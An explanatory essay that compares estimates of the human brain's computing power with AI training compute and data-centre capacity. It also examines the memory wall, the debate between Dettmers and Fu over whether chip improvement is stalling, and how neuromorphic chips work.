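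Moravec used the chess computer Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with chips that did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

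The estimate also depends on how one scales up from the retina to the brain. In the 1980s Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

A bigger problem is that the retina does more than detect edges and movement. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, points out that it also anticipates motion, signals when an expected stimulus is missing, and adapts to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells suggest that the retina alone needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. The brain exceeds the retina by a factor of a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses, volume or energy use, which gives a total of 10¹⁶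 to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives these numbers little weight, because nobody has shown that the job requires networks so large.

### Counting synapses and spikes

Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy, put most weight on a different method. Neurons signal each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which pass between them at junctions called synapses. A model that reproduced each neuron's signals would reproduce the neuron's part in thinking, even if it left out most of its chemistry. So he estimated how many spikes reach synapses every second and how much arithmetic it takes to calculate each one's effect.

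The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks each neuron most plausibly fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Together, the synapses therefore receive 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second. A simple model needs about one FLOP for each spike a synapse receives, and he allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. These figures give a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, and the top figure covers detail that he expects many specialists to consider unnecessary. With 10¹¹ neurons, the range is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks that learning, which changes the synapses, probably fits within the same range because some of the processes involved are slow, but he calls it a significant source of uncertainty. He doubts that the brain's other signals,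 such as slower chemical ones, would add much to the total, though he does not deny that they matter.

Carlsmith then compared the result with image-recognition networks. One such network uses about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If a network as good as a person needed 100 times more computation, and the task used 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain, matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls his inputs "very made-up", but the answer falls within the range from the synapse count.

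A looser check comes from the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit of information. Given that minimum, an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. The brain's operations need not erase bits the way a computer's do, so this is not a strict limit on the brain. Carlsmith still thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more computing power than this.

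Overall, he judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. He also stressed that experts have no consensus and that the software may be very hard to create.

### A gaming computer as a brain

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reduced Carlsmith's synapse count. He preferred 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵ because he traced the higher figure partly to an unexplained number in a talk and partly to a calculation that rounded several numbers up at once. He also preferred the lower firing rate and thought one FLOP per arriving spike was plenty. On one account, a neuron's branches do little more than combine signals with "and" and "or". These choices reduce the total to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

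He would then divide by perhaps another 100, because a programmer who understood how the brain learns could write that method directly for a computer chip instead of simulating neurons. He compares this to multiplying two numbers on a laptop, which is vastly faster than having the laptop simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. He later added the example of a 1990 games console that ran at 3 megahertz. A program that imitated it almost perfectly strained a 3,000-megahertz computer, while looser imitations had run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

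Byrnes acknowledges that he doesn't justify the exact factor of 100, and he does not rely on it. He treats 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming graphics card of the time, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. He therefore gave 75% odds that one gaming computer with that card could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He gave those odds on the assumption that somebody has already discovered how to build such an AI and that people have spent a few years making it efficient. His main doubt is that researchers might miss a principle that saves the brain a lot of computation and use brute force instead. On Metaculus, the median estimate from 108 people was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a somewhat less demanding kind of human-level AI, about 3,000 times his upper bound.

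### Why the estimates are so far apart

Much of the spread comes from multiplying uncertain numbers. In Carlsmith's calculation, the synapse count is uncertain by a factor of 10, the firing rate by another 10, and the computation needed per spike by 100. Together these give a factor of 10,000, the full range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Better measurements could narrow the first two, but the computation per spike depends on how much detail matters, and researchers cannot yet reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs in a behaving animal.

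Most of the remaining difference between estimates comes from the level of detail being simulated. Moravec's figure allows 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which he conceded is probably too few to simulate a single neuron. He was counting on efficient programs that imitate the combined behavior of groups of a thousand neurons. At the other extreme, some researchers have trained a deep network to mimic one neuron closely, and using such a network for every neuron could require about 10²¹ FLOP/s in total. The two totals differ by a factor of ten million, but both could be right because they are for different kinds of program.

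All of these estimates try to establish how much computing power would be enough, which is easier than establishing the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the task to counting the bricks in a bridge, which shows that this many are enough but not how few would do. Chess suggests that a machine can need far less than a brain does. By Byrnes's estimate, a network with fewer than 50 million weights can play better than any person, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. The human brain presumably does science more efficiently than it plays chess, but nobody knows by how much. Carlsmith found the reasons for an estimate below his range stronger than those for one above it.

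### One chip and one data centre

The Nvidia H100 is the standard chip for comparing AI hardware. It is rated at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to the *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power and data centres. This rate, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, is twice what Carlsmith thought would probably be enough. The newer B200 is about two and a half times as fast as the H100. If the brain needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 50 H100s or 20 B200s would match it.

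Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had the computing capacity of about 1.11 million H100s in August 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates. Its rated total is therefore

1.11 × 10⁶ × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, Colossus 2's rated speed equals that of 2.2 million brains. At 10¹⁷ it equals 22,000, and at 10²¹ it equals two. The rating comes from a specification sheet, and real programs run well below it. An H100 is about half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which many programs need. Even at a tenth of its rating, Colossus 2 would match 220,000 brains on the middle estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

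Two years earlier the largest AI data centre had the capacity of 80,000 H100s, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since. But hardware that could run a brain-sized program existed before this boom. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020, four times the top of Carlsmith's range. Moravec's prediction of cheap machines in the 2020s was also roughly right about the hardware, if a gaming card counts, but the human-level robots he expected did not arrive with it.

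### A lifetime of computation

A computer fast enough to run a human-level program is not much use without the program, and present methods require training one. A fairer comparison is therefore between the total computing used to train a model and the total a brain does while a person grows up and learns. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, or about 20 such lifetimes. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 lifetimes. The table repeats the comparison for other estimates of the brain's computing power.

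| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Origin of the rate | 32 years (FLOP) | GPT-4, in lifetimes | Grok 4, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | synapse count, low end | 10²² | 2,100 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | scaling up from the retina | 10²³ | 210 | 5,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | probably enough | 10²⁴ | 21 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | synapse count, high end | 10²⁶ | 0.21 | 5 |
| 10²¹ | probably more than needed | 10³⁰ | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

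Epoch AI infers most training figures from hardware, training time and other clues, and it rates its GPT-4 figure as low-precision. An error of a factor of two or three would matter little compared with the uncertainty about the brain. Grok 4's training used less than one lifetime of brain computation only if the brain runs at more than 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, five times the top of Carlsmith's range. For GPT-4, the threshold is about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is below the top of that range.

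On most of these estimates, developers have had enough raw computing power for years. If there is a shortage, it must be in what the computing is used for, unless the brain estimates are far too low. They could be, because researchers know little about how much computing it takes to imitate a neuron, but the error would have to be well beyond the range that Carlsmith thought plausible.

More computing power could still improve today's systems. Suppose present training methods need 10,000 times as much computation as a brain does to reach the same skill. Human level would then take 10²⁸ FLOP, 20 times Grok 4's total. Developers could get there by building bigger machines or by making training 20 times more efficient. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace a 20-fold increase would take about two years. A relief test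 might well find that computing power was the bottleneck for such a system, even though it already used far more than a brain. But if present methods can't reach human level at any scale, adding computation would run into some other limit.

Results from the largest models suggest that the amount of computation and data alone does not determine how capable a model is. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more training data than any earlier model, but that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that it lacked improvements in method that other companies had made. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final training run used less computation than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. These comparisons are poor tests of whether more computing power helps, because the models differ in method as well as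 size, and OpenAI probably used more computation on GPT-5 overall once its experiments are included. They do show that a better method can make up for a smaller training run.

Byrnes points to another sign that brains and current AI models use computation differently. A person's first twenty years take about 20 times as much computation as one year of work as an adult engineer. For AI, he cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, that training takes several hundred million times as much computation as a year of equivalent work. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the gap. One suggestion is that a brain of our size could keep learning usefully for millions of years, but early humans died of other causes long before that. Byrnes thinks this is partly right but suspects the main reason is that brains and models learn differently.

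### Whether to count evolution

The lifetime comparison starts at birth, and a newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find. Critics can fairly object that training a neural network has to do some of evolution's work as well as a child's. If the brain's inherited design is worth a million lifetimes of learning, the total at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s rises to 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,000 times what Grok 4 took. Counting every nervous system that has ever lived would presumably give a far larger number. (Ajeya Cotra's forecasting model, which draws on Carlsmith's work, turns figures like these into dates.)

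Byrnes replies that the part of the design that matters for intelligence is probably not so elaborate. He thinks it consists largely of the network's layout and the settings of its learning method, and that a small team of programmers could find these by trial and error. Moravec similarly thought the brain must consist mostly of regular structures shaped by experience, because the human genome, at a few billion bits, is far too small to specify the connections of 10¹¹ neurons one by one. Evolution was also an inefficient way to design intelligence. It had to produce animals that survived and bred, and unlike engineers, it could not plan ahead or start over.

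Human engineers also search through many designs before a model's final training run, but Epoch AI's totals cover only that final run. If the comparison includes the evolution of the brain, it should also include these experiments and the seventy years of research whose results engineers can look up.

A critic would probably answer that no one has yet found a design that learns as a child does, and that nobody can say how many more experiments it will take to find one. That is true, so the reply doesn't settle the matter. But this objection is about the computing power needed to find a design. It is no reason to think that a human-level program, once found, would be too slow on existing hardware.

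### Memory and communication

A FLOP count doesn't measure how much data a machine can store or how fast it can move that data to its processors. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which measures national computing capacity in H100s, warns that memory and software are critical to a chip's real performance. Carlsmith gives the same warning about his own estimates.

Moravec assumed one byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 terabytes in total. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores 10 gigabytes or less, partly by comparison with language models that hold similar knowledge. He later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, still a thousandth of Moravec's figure, because of people like Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes suggests that the brain needs many synapses for each stored fact because a synapse both stores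 information and computes with it, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses.

The difference matters a lot for his gaming computer. Its graphics card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second from memory, so it could go through 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second and 100 gigabytes ten times a second. Going through 100 terabytes once would take 100 seconds, which is far too slow for a program that has to use all of it in every thought. Byrnes doubts that any program would have to, since people often need a reminder before they recall something, and most of what they know seems to go unused at any moment. He kept his odds after the correction, even though 100 gigabytes doesn't fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed.

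Taking communication into account can also change the estimate of the brain's speed. The AI researcher Paul Christiano compared the brain's capacity for moving information with that of a 2017 Nvidia chip and found that the brain's was no better, which suggests that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less would be enough. AI Impacts used a benchmark that measures how fast supercomputers follow links through a network. It counted each spike crossing a synapse as following one link and arrived at 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked either calculation.

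Jacob Cannell, who commented on a draft of Byrnes's essay, thinks that training a human-level AI would take about 1,000 graphics chips, because of the memory it needs rather than the arithmetic. A gaming computer could not do this, but it would take up less than a thousandth of Colossus 2. The chips would also have to exchange data quickly enough to work as one machine, and chips have improved faster at arithmetic than at moving data, a problem known as the memory wall.

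## Whether chips can keep improving

Even if existing hardware could run a human-level program, developers want far more computation for training every year, which they can get by buying more chips or better ones. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who works on running neural networks with less memory, thinks chips have almost stopped getting better and the money for more of them will soon run out. The memory wall is central to his argument.

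### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

Chips compute with transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Smaller transistors need less charge to switch, so each operation takes less energy, and more of them fit into the same area.

Wires benefit much less. To send a bit along a wire, a chip has to charge the wire, and Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, give the energy as

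E = ½CV²

where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, or how much charge the wire takes up per volt. Capacitance is proportional to length, so a wire twice as long needs twice the energy. Long wires also need circuits along the way to keep the signal clean, which makes the cost rise faster than the length. Main memory sits on separate chips, typically about a centimetre from the processor, and smaller transistors don't bring it any closer.

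Lee and Bruck collected energy measurements from the engineer Mark Horowitz and from Google. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule, and the nanometre figures in the table refer to two chip generations about a decade apart.

| Operation | 45-nanometre chips | 7-nanometre chips |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit arithmetic operation | 3.7 pJ | 1.31 pJ |
| Fetching 64 bits from ordinary main memory | 1,300 pJ | 1,300 pJ |
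| Fetching 64 bits from high-bandwidth memory | – | 250–450 pJ |

On the older 45-nanometre chips, one fetch from ordinary memory used as much energy as 350 operations. On the newer chips it used as much as 990, although the fetch itself took no more energy than before. (A 64-bit fetch brings in two 32-bit numbers, so the energy per number is half that.) High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips right beside the processor, lowers the ratio to between 190 and 340, slightly below the older chips' 350. McLellan (2021), in *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs*, credits this kind of packaging with a 6.3-fold improvement in memory access between the two generations. The energy needed per unit length of wire improved less than twofold.

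The ratio also depends on which operation is compared with the fetch. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) puts a fetch at 3,556 times the energy of a simple 16-bit addition, but only 512 times that of a 64-bit floating-point addition. By the figures in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), sending a 16-bit number across a chip takes as much energy as about 64 operations on such numbers.

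Memory speed has also fallen behind arithmetic speed. Between 2012 and 2022, Nvidia's chips became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic (about 55% a year), while their bandwidth, the rate at which they can read from memory, grew only 17-fold (about 33% a year), according to Ma and Patterson (2026) in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*.

### A chip that spends its time waiting

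Suppose a language model has 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte, and runs on a single H100 chip. To produce one token, the chip uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations in all. At the H100's rated speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, this takes 0.07 milliseconds.

But the chip also has to read the weights from memory. Ma and Patterson list five stacks of HBM for that generation, each delivering at most 819 gigabytes a second, for a total of about 4,100. Reading 70 gigabytes therefore takes 17 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, so doubling their speed would gain almost nothing.

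The usual remedy is to use each weight for more calculations while it is on the chip. If the chip serves 100 users at once, one pass through the weights produces 100 tokens. The arithmetic then takes 7 milliseconds, while reading the weights still takes 17. The two times are equal at about 240 users. Training allows even more reuse because it processes long stretches of text at once, so it is often limited by arithmetic instead.

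Chip designers use the same trick. Google's AI chips pass data through a grid of 256 by 256 arithmetic units, which Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, says lets them use each fetched number more than 100 times. If an HBM fetch takes 300 picojoules and brings in two numbers that the chip uses 100 times each, the fetch energy per use is 1.5 picojoules, about the same as the arithmetic. This explains how *Energy awareness in low precision neural networks* (2022) can claim that arithmetic often takes more energy than data movement in modern AI chips, when so many other sources say the opposite.

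Reuse has limits because a model also stores intermediate results for each conversation in a key-value cache, which isn't shared between users. Each cache grows with the length of the conversation. Ma and Patterson point out that reasoning models put more strain on memory because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The memory wall is therefore most restrictive for the kind of work developers now want most from their models.

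### Dettmers's case

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published on 10 December 2025, Dettmers complains that people who write about AGI treat computation as abstract when it is physical. He says the cost of moving data grows with the square of the distance. Lee and Bruck put the exponent anywhere from 1 to 3, so the square is a reasonable middle value but not a law. Most of a modern chip's area already goes to memory, and he thinks engineers could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, but that no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

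He then claims that the performance per dollar of graphics chips, which do most AI work, peaked around 2018. In his view, the later gains were ones that engineers could make only once: 16-bit numbers, tensor cores (circuits built specially for multiplying tables of numbers), high-bandwidth memory (HBM), circuits that speed up copying data, 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers. Going from 32 bits to 4 cuts the data a chip has to move for each weight to an eighth, but a 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so there is little left to remove. Dettmers has studied this trade-off himself and thinks that any further change of format will lose as much in one respect as it gains in another. He expects improvements at the level of whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

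Dettmers then argues from a general rule that linear progress needs exponential resources. Suppose each equal step in a model's ability takes ten times as much computation as the last, and the first step costs $100 million. If better chips cut the price of computation tenfold between steps, every step would cost $100 million. With no improvement in chips, the next three steps would cost $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. Dettmers believes that AI has just moved from the first situation to the second, with "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

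Dettmers's title claims more than this. He says true AGI must be able to do physical work, and he doubts that robots will do much of it, mainly because data from the physical world is too expensive to collect. Someone who leaves physical work out of the definition can ignore this point, but still has to answer his argument about chips.

The weakest step in Dettmers's argument is the 2018 peak. He gives no prices or measurements for it, and his chronology is loose, since HBM first appeared in 2013. His result also depends partly on how he counts. If every new feature is a one-off, hardware progress without the one-offs will look flat in almost any period. His forecast depends on whether new one-offs keep arriving, and he names two himself: better HBM, and packaging that joins several smaller chips into one.

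Better chips did not cancel the cost of scaling in the way Dettmers describes, at least recently. Training computation grew fivefold a year. If each chip improved by 55% a year, as in Ma and Patterson's figures, developers still needed a further 3.2-fold increase from other sources every year. AI work gained more than 55% a year from chips because it moved to numbers with fewer bits, a gain that Ma and Patterson's 64-bit figures leave out. Even so, much of the growth came from spending more, and the exponential cost that Dettmers describes as new had existed for years.

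### Fu's reply

Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego, replied within days in an essay called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He also leads a team at the company Together AI that writes kernels, the small programs that do a chip's heavy arithmetic. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he accepts that the constraints are real but thinks developers use their chips badly. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often achieve only about 20% of the chips' rated speed, and the figure is often in single digits when finished models answer users.

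Meta's figures support the 20%. Vladimir Nesov, who comments on AI hardware in online forums, quotes Meta as saying it got 390 trillion operations a second from each chip while training its largest Llama 4 model with 8-bit numbers. If the chips were H100s, that is 19.7% of their 8-bit rating. Meta called this high utilisation, and it is 39% of the 16-bit rating. Some of Fu's unused capacity is therefore the extra speed that 8-bit numbers offer in theory but Meta's training did not achieve.

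Perfect utilisation would multiply the useful computation by five. Fu also expects gains from training with 4-bit numbers, which might double it again, for a factor of ten. At the recent growth of fivefold a year, a factor of ten lasts about 17 months. So if Fu is entirely right about this headroom, it lasts roughly as long as Dettmers expects scaling to continue anyway. Dettmers lists the 4-bit format last among the improvements already used up, because chips already support it, but Fu thinks most of the benefit is still to come, because training runs have barely used it.

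Low utilisation in serving users is weaker evidence for Fu's argument. In the 70-billion-weight example, a chip serving ten users does 0.7 milliseconds of arithmetic for every 17 milliseconds it spends reading from memory, so its utilisation is about 4% even though its memory is always busy. Better software can help by serving more users together or by reading less, but most of the idle arithmetic capacity is idle because the memory cannot supply data fast enough, which is Dettmers's complaint. A utilisation figure can't show how much waste is recoverable unless someone has also measured how busy the memory is.

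Fu also argues that released models are a lagging indicator of what hardware makes possible. Developers trained the models of December 2025 on older hardware, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had hardly come into use, so nobody had yet seen what those chips could do.

The two debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, where Fu said that AI agents had become good enough to help write kernels, which he regards as some of the hardest programming there is. If so, AI systems could recover some of the wasted capacity themselves. Dettmers, who objects to forecasts of AGI but not to AI as a tool, recommends using agents as widely as possible.

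Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic than Fu. *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a page by the investor Sequoia Capital, reports his view that designing models, kernels and chips together can turn individual twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That would take almost seven independent doublings. Dettmers would say they aren't independent, because improvements to the same system tend to overlap.

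### Ways round the memory wall

Physics sets the energy needed to charge a centimetre of wire at a given voltage, but engineers can shorten the distance that data travels. Most proposals therefore move memory and arithmetic closer together, and the main obstacles are heat, price and software.

Putting all the memory on the processor itself is the most obvious solution. On-chip memory delivers tens of terabytes a second, against five to eight for a recent form of HBM, and a fetch from it takes about a hundredth of the energy per byte that main memory needs, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). It also takes up a lot of space. The companies Cerebras and Groq built chips on this principle, and Ma and Patterson recount that language models soon outgrew them, so both companies had to add external memory. (Chips modelled on the brain keep memory beside the computing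 units too, and meet what *Memory Wall is not gone* (2026) calls a new memory wall, because on-chip storage costs them so much area and energy.)

Another approach puts small processors inside the memory chips. The company UPMEM reported that this made its hardware 20 times more power-efficient. Lee and Bruck cite an independent evaluation in which the same hardware used 11 to 20% less energy on some database tasks and 58% more on others. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, prefer to stack separate processor and memory chips. One version of this matches HBM's bandwidth with a half to a third of the power, but a stack has less surface area to release heat.

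They also propose stacking flash memory, the kind in phones and memory sticks, the way HBM stacks ordinary memory. They roughly estimate that one stack would hold 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for an HBM stack, and would read just as fast. Flash wears out with repeated writing and is slow to begin a read, so it would suit a finished model's weights, which stay the same, but not the key-value cache, which changes with every token.

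None of this requires new physics, so the memory wall looks like an engineering barrier, though a difficult one. Lee and Bruck are more pessimistic. Fetching data now takes up to about 1,000 times the resources of an operation, and they expect that ratio to reach 3,000 by 2030 if wiring trends continue. They warn of a plateau in AI unless designers bring computation closer to data. Their proposal would increase sales of advanced memory, and one of them works for SK Hynix, which makes it. But their warning is about chips that keep computation and data apart, and the industry is already moving away from that design.

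Dettmers has underestimated how much memory manufacturing could improve before. As a doctoral student, he wrote that stacked memory was "almost not economically viable" because manufacturing was so unreliable. HBM stacks have since reached 16 layers, and Nvidia's leading AI chips depend on them. He was right that they are difficult to make, which is one reason they remain expensive.

### The forecast ten months later

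Dettmers's forecast of one or two years runs to December 2026 or December 2027, so it is still open. He also suggested that Google's Gemini might mark the start of a plateau, but the evidence so far is against this. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, which is about 126 for GPT-4. The best score rose from about 154 in December 2025 to 167 in September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. That is a rate of about 17 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimated trend of 14 since September 2024.

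The index measures models, so it doesn't show whether chips improved. Spending also rose steeply over the same period. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than the year before. Not all of that is for AI chips, but the companies would still add much more capacity than in 2025 even if a dollar bought no more computation. The index's steady yearly gain as resources multiply is also what Dettmers's rule about linear progress predicts.

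Memory bandwidth is a closer test of his claim about hardware. In Ma and Patterson's table, the five HBM stacks of the H100 generation deliver at most 4,100 gigabytes a second. The eight stacks of Nvidia's 2026 Rubin generation deliver up to 2,048 each, or about 16,400 in total. Bandwidth per chip is therefore still growing, and the fourfold increase in four years, or 41% a year, is faster than in the decade to 2022.

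However, much of it came from adding parts. Each chip has more stacks, and the newest stacks have twice as many connections as the previous version, though each connection runs slightly slower. Nvidia has also started to count each piece of processor silicon as a GPU (graphics chip), so a future rack of 576 "GPUs" will contain 144 packages of four pieces each. Measuring improvement per chip therefore makes a chip with more silicon look like one with better silicon.

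Prices support Dettmers more clearly. Ma and Patterson report that the cost of HBM rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per unit of bandwidth and per gigabyte. The cost of bandwidth in ordinary DDR4 memory fell by 55% between 2022 and 2025, but DDR4 is far too slow for this work. Memory chips also used to become four times denser every three to six years, but the latest fourfold gain will take more than ten. AI systems may still have become cheaper for the work they do, because HBM, their scarcest component, is only part of their price.

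Performance per watt has improved mainly through redesign. McLellan reports that moving from 45 to 7 nanometres reduced the energy of basic operations only 2.6-fold on average. HBM delivers about 41 gigabytes a second per watt, ten times as much as ordinary DDR5 modules, and Jouppi says Google's grid of arithmetic units cut the energy overhead of each operation more than tenfold. Dettmers would call both of these one-off gains, with some reason, since a chip that already uses HBM can't gain from switching to it again.

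Efficiency matters because electricity is itself becoming a limit. Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the record for computing capacity at one site keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about elevenfold in two years. Such a site would need about 10 gigawatts with no gain in efficiency, or about 5 if efficiency improved by 40% a year. At that pace, better chips would postpone the limit by less than a year. Nesov expects money to run short at a similar point. He thinks that once a single training system costs around $100 billion, growth will slow to the pace of chip improvement unless reliable AI agents change the economics.

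Progress in AI could continue even if hardware improvement slowed. Lockwood (2026), who supported the training of a very large model, recounts in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that Microsoft and OpenAI built an enormous machine to train a successor to GPT-4 and that the result "wasn't very good". OpenAI withdrew the model in July 2025. The index kept rising after that, so better methods probably account for some of the rise. Dettmers himself notes that small Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI have come close to the best models with far fewer chips. He uses this to argue that expensive data centres are a risky investment, which may well be true. But if clever methods can replace so much hardware, a halt in hardware progress is a poor reason to say that AGI will never happen.

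### What to look for by the end of 2027

A fair test of the dispute over chips would keep the training job fixed, with the same network, data and final accuracy. The experimenter would find the lowest cost of running that job on the chips and software of December 2025. At the end of 2027, the experimenter would repeat the test with the chips and software of that date, with the new chips and old software, and with the old chips and new software.

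Suppose the original job costs $100 million. Running new software on the old chips halves the cost to $50 million, running the old software on new chips cuts it by a fifth to $80 million, and using both brings it down to $40 million. Dettmers would then be right that chips had nearly stopped improving per dollar, and Fu would be right that there was plenty of unused capacity. If new chips alone brought the cost down to $40 million, Dettmers would be wrong about hardware. If they brought it down to around $65 million, the result would be open to argument, mostly about which of the chips' improvements could be repeated.

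The experimenter should record electricity use as well as price, because a shortage can make a better chip look like a worse bargain. Memory, for example, became much more expensive in 2026 when demand exceeded supply. The job should also include a second part in which the trained model answers long requests, since a chip that does well in training may still spend most of its time waiting for data from memory when it serves users.

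Dettmers's forecast about scaling needs a separate test. If the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 14 points a year, it would reach about 184 by the end of 2027. A score still below 172 despite much larger training runs would be good evidence for his forecast, unless developers had held back their best models for safety or legal reasons. A score near 184 would refute the plateau, but it would be evidence against his view of scaling only if larger runs had produced the gain. To find that out, a developer would have to run a relief test of computing power and publish the scores.

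## Whether computers need a more brain-like structure

Engineers get around the memory wall by moving memory closer to the circuits that do arithmetic. In a brain, memory and computation are already in the same place. Some researchers want to copy the brain more fully, with chips laid out like networks of neurons. They claim that such chips would be cheaper to run and that they would make possible a kind of intelligence that ordinary chips cannot produce. Energy savings support only the first claim, though people often cite them for both. A chip could cut the electricity bill of today's AI a hundredfold without making it any more capable.

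### What an ordinary chip can imitate

Turing's point that all digital computers are equivalent, given enough memory and time, applies to brain-like digital chips too. An ordinary chip can simulate a brain-like one by storing a description of its current state, applying its rules to work out the next state, and repeating.

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used this equivalence to check their work in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. They adapted a language model to Loihi 2, Intel's experimental brain-like chip, and wrote a version in PyTorch, a standard tool for running neural networks on ordinary computers. The chip's output closely matched that of the PyTorch simulation.

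Analogue devices, like neurons, have values that vary continuously, so a digital chip can't copy them exactly. But noise limits how much those values can convey. If noise blurs a voltage by 1%, an 8-bit number with its 256 levels already makes finer distinctions than the device can hold reliably. The simulation won't reproduce the device's exact errors, but a skill that depended on exact errors would not survive from one run to the next. (Penrose's non-computable physics, if it existed, would be an exception.)

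So if brain-like chips make something new possible, it must be because they are cheaper or faster, or because they change what researchers choose to try. Suppose a robot's controller reacts in 10 milliseconds on a brain-like chip but takes 10 seconds when simulated on an ordinary chip. Both versions compute the same thing, but only the robot with the brain-like chip can catch a falling cup. Researchers may also never try a learning method that takes a year to simulate.

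### How brain-like chips work

Chips modelled on the brain are called neuromorphic, and they borrow up to three of its features.

The most widely used brain-like feature is computing where the data is stored. Loihi 2 has 120 small cores, each with its own memory and room for up to 8,192 artificial neurons. IBM's NorthPole chip has 256 cores and 224 megabytes of memory, and it keeps all of a network's weights and intermediate results on the chip. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) describe a rack of servers they built with NorthPole chips.

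Another brain-like feature is the use of sparse pulses. A neuron uses most of its energy when it signals, and an event-driven chip computes only when a pulse arrives. Suppose 1,000 artificial neurons each connect to 1,000 others, making a million connections. An ordinary chip usually processes all of them. If only 2% of the neurons fire, an event-driven chip processes 20,000. If half of them fire, it saves at most half the work, and routing the pulses may take more work than it saves.

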